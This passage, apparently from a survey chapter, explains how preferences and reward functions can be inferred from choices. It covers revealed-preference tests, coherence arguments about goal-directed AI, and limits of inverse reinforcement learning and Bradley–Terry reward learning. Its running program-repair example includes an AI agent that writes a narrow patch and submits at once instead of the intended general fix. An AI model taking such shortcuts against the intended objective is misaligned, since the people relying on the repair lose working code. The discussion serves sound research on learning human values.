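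Halevy and colleagues propose looser bounds that use only the purchases and the assumption that more is better. These bounds leave our mixed bundle and the two loaves unranked. An analyst who needs the ranking can offer the shopper a direct choice between the two bundles, since such a choice can reveal a dislike of mixtures that no ordinary budget would.

### What more data can settle

Direct choices between pairs are also the simplest case in which more observations settle the ranking. Suppose someone strictly prefers x to y, her preferences are continuous, and more is better. By continuity, she also prefers a bundle slightly smaller than x to one slightly larger than y. If an experimenter keeps offering her pairs that come arbitrarily close to every possible pair, she will eventually face two such bundles and choose the first. Since x is larger than the bundle she chose and y is smaller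 than the one she rejected, every candidate utility function must then rank x above y. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, prove that a finite number of these choices can settle the ranking of all but an arbitrarily small share of pairs.

Purchases from budgets are harder to learn from, because the shopper picks from everything she can afford and the analyst cannot choose which options she compares. The analyst can collect a growing list of purchases whose prices come arbitrarily close to all possible prices, and at each stage pick any well-behaved preference that fits the list so far. Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that, under certain conditions, these picks still converge to the shopper's true preference.

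One of the conditions limits how sharply her purchases can change with income. A related condition, called *Lipschitz*, applies to the preferences themselves. It requires that, within any bounded range of bundles that stays away from zero, the gap between neighbouring indifference curves at one point is at most a fixed multiple of the gap at another. Without such a condition, even unlimited purchase data may not determine her preferences. Lloyd Shapley constructed two different preferences that lead to the same purchases at all prices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, note that direct choices between pairs of bundles would distinguish the two.

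Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, show what Mas-Colell's work implies for a finite record of purchases. If preferences are continuous, strictly convex and Lipschitz, and more is better, then whenever the shopper strictly prefers x to y, some finite number of purchases reveals that preference. The number depends on the pair, and after any fixed number of purchases some pairs remain undecided. With enough data, the analyst can also predict what she would buy at new prices to within any chosen margin. Malhotra and colleagues call it surprising that the result requires the Lipschitz assumption, because no finite list of purchases can test that assumption.

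### When estimates converge to the true preference

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, extend the question from shopping to choices of any kind. An experimenter offers one pair after another, and after each choice selects a preference that fits everything so far. The estimates converge to the true preference under three conditions:

1. The set of options meets some technical requirements, which shopping baskets and lotteries over a finite list of prizes satisfy.
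2. The experiments are *exhaustive*. The options offered come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually compares every two options she uses.
3. The preferences under consideration are all *locally strict*, and they form a *closed* class. Locally strict means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to them for which the first is strictly better. Closed means that a sequence of preferences in the class cannot converge to one outside it.

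Local strictness rules out whole regions of indifference, much as local non-satiation does for a shopper. This excludes the constant utility function, but without closedness it is not enough to determine the preferences. Suppose someone always prefers more juice, up to one litre, and the experimenter offers many different amounts but never zero. Consider a utility function that starts at 1 for zero juice, falls linearly to 0 at 1/k of a litre, and then rises linearly to 1 at a full litre. If the smallest amount offered so far is a hundredth of a litre, the function with k = 200 fits every choice, because it is increasing over all the amounts offered. Yet it gives zero juice the same utility as a full litre.

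More experiments do not remove the problem, because when the experimenter offers smaller amounts, a larger k moves the dip closer to zero and the function fits again. Each of these preferences is locally strict, but they converge to one in which having no juice is as good as having any amount, which is neither locally strict nor correct. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the true preference and however the experimenter chooses the pairs, some sequence of locally strict preferences fits all the choices at every stage and converges to indifference among all options.

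Assuming that more is better removes the dip. For shopping baskets, Chambers and colleagues prove that this assumption, together with a weak form of transitivity, gives a closed class of locally strict preferences. In an earlier paper, they prove that under similar assumptions, as the experiment grows, either the choices eventually contradict every preference in the class or the candidate set shrinks until its members are arbitrarily close to one another.

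The juice example also shows that an infinite record of choices can identify a preference even when no finite part of it does. If the experimenter had the choices from all her infinitely many pairs, continuity alone would rule out the dip and identify the preference, but after any finite number of choices the dip is still possible. Results that assume knowledge of a person's entire preference can therefore be a poor guide to what an actual experiment will show.

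People also make mistakes, so there may be no preference in the class that fits every choice. Chambers and colleagues then select the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. As the number of choices grows, this preference converges in probability to the true one if the experimenter draws options at random from the whole range, ties have probability zero, and the person is more likely than not to pick the option she prefers. The experimenter does not need to know how often the person errs or on which pairs.

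### How lotteries fix the sizes of differences

All these results recover only a ranking. To learn how much more someone likes tea than coffee, an analyst needs a further assumption, most commonly *expected utility*. Under this assumption, the value of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

For the person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can set the utility of water to 0 and tea to 1, and call the unknown utility of coffee c. A lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise has expected utility p, so she takes the coffee if c is greater than p and the lottery if c is smaller. If she prefers coffee to a 30 per cent chance of tea, but prefers a 50 per cent chance of tea to coffee, then c lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The analyst can then offer a 40 per cent chance, and keep halving the range. Starting from the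 range 0 to 1, ten such questions locate c to within about 0.001.

Suppose the answers close in on 0.4. Any other utility function V that fits must satisfy

V(coffee) = 0.4 V(tea) + 0.6 V(water).

If we write A for V(water) and B for V(tea) − V(water), then V equals A for water, A + 0.4B for coffee and A + B for tea. Every candidate is therefore our original function multiplied by a positive number B and shifted by A. The choices now determine utility except for its scale and zero point, which we are free to set, as we do for temperature when we choose Celsius or Fahrenheit.

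Her choices among lotteries also rule out utility functions that the ranking alone allowed. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water would make her indifferent between coffee and a 50 per cent chance of tea, while utilities of 100, 2 and 1 would lower that chance to about 1 per cent. Squaring our numbers gives 1, 0.16 and 0, which keeps the order of the drinks but would make her indifferent at 16 per cent.

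With more outcomes, the analyst can place each one between the best and the worst in the same way. Chambers and colleagues confirm that expected utility meets their conditions for convergence, provided that the person is not indifferent among all outcomes. The experiment need not cover all lotteries. In our example, lotteries that give each drink a probability of at least 30 per cent would be enough, because under expected utility the ranking of those lotteries determines the ranking of the rest.

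Expected utility theory is testable. If she strictly prefers coffee to a 30 per cent chance of tea, with water otherwise, then c is above 0.3. A 50 per cent chance of coffee is then worth more than 0.15, so she must prefer it to a 15 per cent chance of tea, again with water otherwise in both lotteries. If she strictly prefers the 15 per cent chance of tea, no utilities for the three drinks are consistent with both choices.

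But passing some of these tests does not confirm that coffee's utility is 0.4. Suppose she weights the better drink in a lottery by the square of its probability and gives the rest of the weight to the worse drink. Her indifference between coffee and a 40 per cent chance of tea then means that coffee's utility is 0.16. As long as every lottery offers a single drink or water, both theories predict the same choices. Their predictions differ when a lottery can yield either tea or coffee. Expected utility makes an even chance of the two as good as a 70 per cent chance of tea, while the rival theory makes it as good as a 61 per cent chance. An experiment without such lotteries would give a precise utility for coffee, but whether it was 0.4 or 0.16 would depend entirely on which theory the analyst assumed.

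### Why the right ranking can come with the wrong utilities

Even when the theory is correct and its utilities are unique up to scale and origin, a careless choice of scale can spoil the estimate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give an example in which the estimated ranking is exactly right at every stage, but the estimated utilities converge to a constant. We can build one from the three drinks:

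| Stage | Water | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.004 | 1.01 |

In each row, coffee's utility is 40 per cent of the way from water's to tea's, so all three rows give the same ranking of lotteries. But if the pattern continues, the utilities approach 1, 1 and 1, which would mean she doesn't care what she drinks.

Fixing two of the utilities in advance prevents this. Chambers and colleagues consider lotteries that pay different amounts of money, with probabilities that may depend on uncertain events. They set the utility of the lowest amount to 0 and that of the highest to 1, and assume that better odds of more money are never worse. Under a broad family of theories, if the rankings converge, the utilities then converge too. If the person maximises expected utility using her own beliefs about the events, the analyst also recovers those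 beliefs.

### Tests of narrower theories

Each restriction on the form of the utility function rules out some candidates. Many of these restrictions have their own tests, and Dziewulski and colleagues cite work on many of them.

*Additive separability* means that total utility is a sum of separate utilities, one for each good. The benefit of another apple then doesn't depend on how many loaves the shopper has. Varian gave a test in 1983 that splits the Afriat inequalities up by good. If the separate utilities are concave, there must be numbers uᵢₜ for each good i and purchase t, and positive numbers λₜ, such that

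uᵢₛ ≤ uᵢₜ + λₜ pᵢₜ(xᵢₛ − xᵢₜ)

for every good and every two purchases. Each purchase has a single λ that all its goods share, and this makes the test stricter than GARP.

Suppose a shopper buys two apples and four loaves at prices (1, 1), then three apples and one loaf at prices (2, 1). On the first occasion she spent 6, and the second bundle would have cost 4. On the second occasion she spent 7, and the first bundle would have cost 8. GARP holds because only the first purchase reveals a preference. But adding the two inequalities for apples gives λ₁ ≥ 2λ₂, and adding the two for loaves gives λ₁ ≤ λ₂. No positive λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy both, so no sum of concave utilities for apples and loaves can explain her purchases.

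Tests of expected utility usually use data on purchases of claims that pay 1 if a particular event occurs. In 1986, Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava adapted the Afriat inequalities to risk-averse buyers, whose utility is concave, when the analyst knows the probabilities. In 2014, Kubler, Selden and Wei found an equivalent condition on the prices and quantities alone, so the analyst doesn't have to search for unknown utilities. In 2020, Polisson, Quah and Renou dropped the assumption of concavity. They replace the infinitely many bundles in each budget with a finite list, built from zero and the quantities that appear anywhere in the data, and look for utilities that make each purchase the best on its list.

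Often the analyst does not know what probabilities the buyer has in mind. *Subjective expected utility* allows her any beliefs, as long as she keeps them from one purchase to the next. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the test for risk-averse buyers in 2015. Two purchases can be enough to fail it:

| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a sun claim | Rain claims bought | Sun claims bought |
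|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

At purchase 1, she could have swapped a small amount of her rain claims for twice as many sun claims. She declined, even though she would have less money if it was sunny than if it rained and, being averse to risk, would value extra money at least as much if it was sunny. She must therefore think rain is at least twice as likely as sun. By the same reasoning, purchase 2 implies that she thinks sun is at least twice as likely as rain. No fixed beliefs are consistent with both purchases. Her choices still satisfy GARP, because she could not have afforded the second bundle at purchase 1.

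If the analyst knew that rain and sun were equally likely, the first purchase alone would fail the test, with or without risk aversion, because two rain claims and three sun claims would have offered the same chances of the same payoffs for 7 instead of 8.

*Exponential discounting*, a model of choices over time, multiplies utility by the same factor δ for each day of delay. Someone who strictly prefers 10 today to 11 tomorrow must have u(10) > δu(11). If she also strictly prefers 11 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days, she must have δ³¹u(11) > δ³⁰u(10), which simplifies to δu(11) > u(10). Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no combination of δ and u fits both. In 2019, Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito worked out how to test whether choices fit exponential discounting when people divide a budget between several dates.

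### How many choices it takes to learn a preference

A theory that can fit almost any answers is hard to refute and hard to learn from. One measure of this flexibility is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, from machine learning. When each question is a choice between two options, the VC dimension is the largest n for which the theory can fit all 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers to some list of n questions. If there is no largest n, the dimension is infinite.

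Expected utility for our three drinks, with tea known to be best and water worst, has a VC dimension of 1. The theory allows her either to prefer coffee to a 40 per cent chance of tea or not. But it never allows all four combinations of answers to two questions about lotteries, because each answer shows only which side of some threshold coffee's utility c lies on, and two thresholds divide the range into three parts. The assumption that more is better has an infinite VC dimension. On the line where apples and loaves add up to ten, no bundle contains at least as much of everything as another, so the assumption allows any ranking of them. An experimenter could ask a million questions about separate pairs of such bundles without any chance of refuting it.

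Pathikrit Basu and Echenique used this measure to compare theories of choice under uncertainty. They found that the VC dimension of expected utility grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. It grows exponentially for Choquet expected utility, in which the weights a person puts on events need not add up as probabilities do. In max-min expected utility, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. Its VC dimension is finite with two states but infinite with three or more. A good fit to a few dozen choices can therefore be meaningful evidence for expected utility but almost no evidence for the more flexible theories.

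The VC dimension also determines whether an analyst can promise accurate predictions in advance. A class of preferences is *learnable*, in the "probably approximately correct" sense, if some number of randomly drawn questions is enough to find an accurate preference, whichever member of the class is true. With that many answers, the analyst can be, say, 95 per cent sure of finding a preference that predicts at least 99 per cent of further choices correctly. For choices between pairs, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

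Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked in 2006 whether purchases from budgets are learnable in this sense. They used a related measure, since a purchase is a list of quantities rather than a yes or no. They found that the class of all possible behaviour by utility-maximising shoppers is too complex to learn, but becomes learnable if purchases cannot change too sharply with income. Every strict preference still eventually shows up in a growing record, but the number of purchases needed depends on the preference, which the analyst does not know. Without further limits, no fixed number is enough for all shoppers.

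Even for learnable classes, the known guarantees can demand a great deal of data. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues measure the utility of a bundle as the number u for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and u units of every good. They consider choices with random mistakes, where the chance of choosing correctly stays clearly above one half. If utilities do not change too steeply, then with n choices, d goods and a VC dimension of V, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

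C (K √(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/d),

where δ is now the accepted risk of failure, and C and K are constants that do not depend on the true preference. This bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)). Halving it takes 16 times as many choices with two goods, and about a million times as many with ten.

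## Can every behaviour be explained by some objective?

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the agent's options and that the agent picks the best one, apart from random slips. If we drop either assumption, every behaviour fits some objective. Unlike the constant utility function, these objectives can rank what the agent did strictly above everything it could have done instead.

### A utility function for whatever happened

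*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges. But if utility can depend on the whole sequence of purchases, a function that assigns 1 to this sequence and 0 to every other fits her choices just as well. If she had bought two apples and ten oranges instead, a function of the same kind would have fitted those choices too.

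We can do the same for any policy that picks one action in each situation. Let a history h be everything the agent has seen and done up to some moment, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

If we sum these utilities over the steps, an agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no other action gives more. When the agent's actions can prolong the task, departing from the policy once might raise the total by adding steps. We can prevent this by setting the utility to 0 at every step from the first departure onwards.

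The construction works for any policy. In the program repair example, it fits both an agent that writes the patch and submits at once and one that writes the general fix and checks it. It predicts nothing, because we need to know the policy before we can write down U. However the agent continues, some function of this kind will fit both the record so far and what the agent does next.

GARP does not exclude these functions, because a cycle needs options that appear on more than one menu. The shopper who bought rice, then beans, then oats failed the test because the rice she chose in week 1 was the same good as the rice she turned down in week 3. If "rice in week 1" and "rice in week 3" are different goods, no good appears on more than one menu, so there is no cycle. To test the shopper, the economist has to assume that her preferences don't depend on the week.

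### When do two options count as the same?

In the early 1990s the philosopher John Broome discussed this problem using a traveller named Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains.

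These preferences look like a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home is two options, because it is cowardly only if the alternative was mountaineering. His ranking is then consistent, with home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, then mountaineering, and finally home instead of mountaineering.

If everyone may reply in this way, no choices can show that someone's preferences are inconsistent, because each menu can have its own version of every option. The reply also requires Maurice to have a preference between the two ways of staying at home. His choices can never reveal that preference, because the two can't be on the same menu.

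Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice may be a good enough reason for a preference, while a different week number usually isn't. Consistency then rules out some choices again, but only by relying on a judgement about which differences could matter. Broome argued that people who think no preference is irrational in itself cannot make that judgement, and so have hardly any consistency requirements left.

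The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. This definition works for someone checking her own preferences, but it is circular for an analyst who is trying to infer what the agent cares about from her choices. The analyst has to decide which features of an option count before looking for an objective, and choices that fail a consistency test under one decision can pass it under another.

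### The dispute over coherence arguments

AI safety researchers have argued for years about a version of this problem. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory will, in some situation, give up something it wants and get nothing in return.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for consistent preferences in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap to onion, and another to mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, because she could have had the same slice and kept the penny.

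Similar arguments can yield numerical values, such as a price per life. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life, but turns down a dialysis machine that would save three lives for $100,000. It could save more lives with the same money by buying the machine instead of the transplant. When no such improvement is possible, the hospital's spending is consistent with a single price per life, at least if each option is small compared with the budget.

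Yudkowsky gives an example with gambles, adapted from an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. As with the lotteries over coffee and tea, no utilities are consistent with both preferences.

The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If she won the toss, she would pay another penny to switch back.

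Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments rather than proofs. They also take for granted what the agent wants, including that she would rather keep her pennies.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that coherence does not make an agent *goal-directed*. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains this term as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, attributes two premises to Shah: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. A music box maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each note of its tune, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Similarly, the pizza buyer who pays a penny and ends up where she started has lost nothing if her utility function gives 1 to that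 history.

The *Comment* accepts this argument as technically sound but maintains that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that cares about outcomes to some extent, and keeps losing them through inconsistent choices, has a reason to become more consistent. Another reply is that developers often reward AI systems for results, and a system that went round in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove that behaviour. These are good reasons to expect some AI systems to pursue outcomes, but they rest on premises about what agents already care about or how developers train them, which leaves intact Shah's point that coherence alone would not be enough.

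One way to add such a premise is to restrict what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers agents who care only about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose the pizza buyer starts with ten pennies, and her utility can depend only on the slice and the money she has at the end. She finishes with mushroom and nine pennies, when she could have had mushroom and ten. A utility function that assigns 1 to mushroom with nine pennies and 0 to everything else still fits her choices, but no function fits if the analyst also assumes that more money is better. To test her choices, the analyst needs both the restriction to final states and some knowledge of which final states are better, like the dominance ordering that made choices from menus testable.

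### Can an agent avoid losses without a utility function?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, raises a different objection to coherence arguments. Supporters of these arguments often cite theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, but Thornley finds no theorem that proves this. The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, and it does not involve dominated strategies.

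One of the axioms is *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. She can't be indifferent, because then she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent that has one.

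A gap in her preferences seems to expose her to losses. If she has the egg and the dollar, she might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She would be a dollar worse off, although neither swap went against her preferences.

But her preferences do not require her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she turned down earlier. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every such trap without making her act against a preference. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one.

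A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong because the theorems exist, and asked for a more compelling case against completeness. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour with having some kind of consistency. The complete class theorem, one result he relies on, fits that description. But as Thornley points out, it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

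Preferential gaps also mean that failing the test doesn't prove an agent can be exploited, even when everyone agrees on what the options are. Suppose we offer the same person one choice at a time, with a fresh start before each. She might take the album over the egg plus a dollar, and the egg over the album. If we assume that an extra dollar is always better, these choices form a cycle with a strict link, so no utility function rationalises them. But if she follows Thornley's policy, she will never lose a dollar this way within a single sequence of trades.

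### When the agent may be irrational

An analyst also needs some idea of how well the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal may not have wanted to fail. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns each possible reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A perfect planner returns a policy that maximises R. Other planners might look only one step ahead, or minimise R.

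Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the agent's entire policy π, so further observation can't help. The analyst has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can return π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

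Suppose the program-repairing agent writes the patch and submits at once, and would also have submitted at once after writing the general fix. It may be a good planner that wants to finish quickly, or it may have exactly the intended objective and a planner that minimises it. The second explanation fits because the patch followed by immediate submission has the lowest return, 0, and submitting at once after the general fix gives 1 instead of 3. Watching the agent repair other programs could not distinguish this explanation from one in which it is a perfect planner with the reverse of the intended objective, because minimising R and maximising −R lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

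Armstrong and Mindermann call some of the pairs that fit *degenerate*. They give three, which exist for any policy:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. It therefore fits when combined with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Let R_π give 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to all others. The greedy planner then always picks π's action.
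- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under −R_π, that is the action worth −1, which is again π's.

R_π is the utility function from the start of this section, with states in place of histories. Under the first pair, the agent wants nothing. Under the second, it never makes a mistake, and under the third, every choice it makes is a mistake.

A machine that tried to help the agent could do great harm by acting on the wrong pair. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best possible expected return and the return that the policy achieves. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

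max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

We can see why by comparing a reward function with its reverse. We choose the reward function R with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. If the machine's policy falls short of the best by x, its regret under R is x, and it is D − x above the worst. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the regret is D − x. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more. In the program repair example, D is 3, and a policy that earns 2 has a regret of 1 under the intended objective and 2 under its reverse.

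This bound describes the worst case. A machine with good reason to think the reversed objective unlikely could expect to do much better, but it can't get that reason from the agent's behaviour.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't infer an objective from behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data equally well. They measure something's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

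A program that describes any fitting pair needs only a little more code to produce the policy, since it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. A little more code again turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits, the indifferent planner p_π and the zero reward function therefore satisfy

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the extra code. The same is true of the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are nearly as simple as any explanation can be.

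A sensible pair matches our judgements about what a person wants and where she goes wrong. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and differs in complexity by at most c. An analyst who relies on simplicity therefore has little basis for deciding whether people want the things they pursue or want to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible one, but these arguments do not prove it. A sensible pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, thinking about irrelevant digits from their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such effect. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and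 even within one person, which suggests that a description of behaviour does not already contain them.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can convert one pair into another. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

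Even in a reasonable language, c may not be negligible. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If c is 20 bits, two pairs can count as comparably simple even though the prior favours one of them by a factor of about a million. In the NeurIPS conference reviews (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft similarly complained that it gave no upper limit for its constant and that its result became exponentially weaker as the constant grew. The same reviewer thought the draft had not justified its assumption about the complexity of the sensible pair, but found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

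Other critics question the conjecture itself. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing her values and her imperfect way of pursuing them. In that case the sensible pair would be about as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would have no advantage. Armstrong answers that the sensible pair contains extra information, because it also determines which choices are mistakes. But extra information need not make a program longer. For example, a short set of physical laws may be the simplest description of everything that happens, and it also implies what would have happened in other circumstances. Nobody knows the shortest program for human behaviour, so the conjecture remains open.

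The mirror image is harder to dismiss. A programmer can turn a greedy planner into an anti-greedy one by replacing a search for the largest number with a search for the smallest, and the two searches take about the same amount of code in ordinary programming languages. Simplicity might therefore favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones but give little guidance about its sign.

The analyst therefore has to assume something about the planner, and that assumption may be wrong. One example is that people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot provide them. They note that people regularly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, the idea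 that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. Under this assumption, a hasty choice is weaker evidence of someone's preferences than a considered one, and a planner that puts effort into getting the worst result is implausible.

### What comparisons between answers leave open

AI developers often learn what people want by asking them which of two answers is better. The standard *Bradley–Terry model* is the logit model from the introduction: the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that an evaluator picks the first. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, asks what happens when evaluators don't look equally closely at every pair. In this model,

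log odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a careful evaluator would find. The attention β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one.

Suppose evaluators pick answer A over answer B three times out of four. The log odds are about 1.1, and each of these explanations fits:

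| Reward difference (A minus B) | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.1 |

In the first row, A is slightly better; in the second, A is much better but the evaluators barely notice; and in the third, B is better but evaluators tend to pick A out of habit. Xing proves that, for any number of answers, any assumed rewards and levels of attention reproduce the data exactly if each default is set to the observed log odds minus βΔ. More comparisons of the same kind only measure the log odds more precisely.

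If the analyst can assume that there are no defaults, the majority vote on each pair identifies the better answer. But any rewards that rank the answers in the same order still fit the votes, because the attention given to each pair can offset any change in the size of the difference. An even split does not show that two answers are equally good. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer, and both can lead to a 50–50 vote.

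The number of votes is then a poor guide to how much an analyst has learned. Even if the analyst knows the level of attention, β, and there are no defaults, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows roughly in proportion to 1/β² when attention is low. If attention falls to a tenth of its level, the analyst needs about a hundred times as many votes.

To learn the sizes of the reward differences as well, the analyst can also assume that attention is the same for every pair. The analyst can test this assumption when there are three or more answers. If it holds, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, because the reward differences do. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer and C the worst. Evaluators choose A over B about 60 per cent of the time, A over C about 60 per cent and B over C about 88 per cent, because they pay more attention to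 the last pair. The three log odds are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0, so the assumption fails here.

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway will conclude that B is the best answer, even though every majority is correct. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted ranking follows the total number of wins. If there are 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 128 times and A wins 120 times.

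Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The part of the log odds that no single set of scores could explain was 4.2 per cent of the total, measured by squared size, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where the only cause was sampling noise. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). It may also reflect the mix of people and kinds of question in the votes, which can produce cycles without any lapse of attention.

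Passing the test would not have shown that the scores measure quality. If evaluators attend equally to every pair but favour concise answers, and each answer's concision gives it a fixed bonus, the log odds still add up to zero around every cycle. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and its scores are the true rewards, up to scale, plus the bonus. The analyst can learn which answer is better only by making an assumption about defaults that cannot be checked against the votes. Learning how much better it is also requires an assumption about attention.

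## What does an agent's sequential behaviour reveal about its reward function?

If we don't know how well an agent chooses, its behaviour fits any reward function. So we assume we do know, and consider first an agent that always acts optimally, then one whose choices vary around the best ones in a known way. In both cases, we also assume that we know how likely each action is to lead to each state, and that we have watched the agent long enough to know its policy in every state it reaches.

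### Inequalities for an optimal policy

In Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the simplest case has a reward that depends only on the state. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s) for the expected return from s onwards if the agent follows its policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

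Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sums run over the possible next states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives these inequalities from Bellman's optimality condition, which requires that the agent can never gain by changing one action and then going back to its policy. The reward in s itself drops out because the agent gets it whatever it does next.

V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights determined by the policy and the environment. The inequalities are therefore linear in the rewards, just as Afriat's are linear in the utilities and the λs, and both can be solved by linear programming. In both cases, multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution.

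Afriat's inequalities can fail to have a solution because they require every λ to be positive, which rules out setting everything to zero. Ng and Russell's inequalities, unlike Afriat's, always have a solution, since every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero. On their own, they therefore cannot test whether an agent is maximising a reward function.

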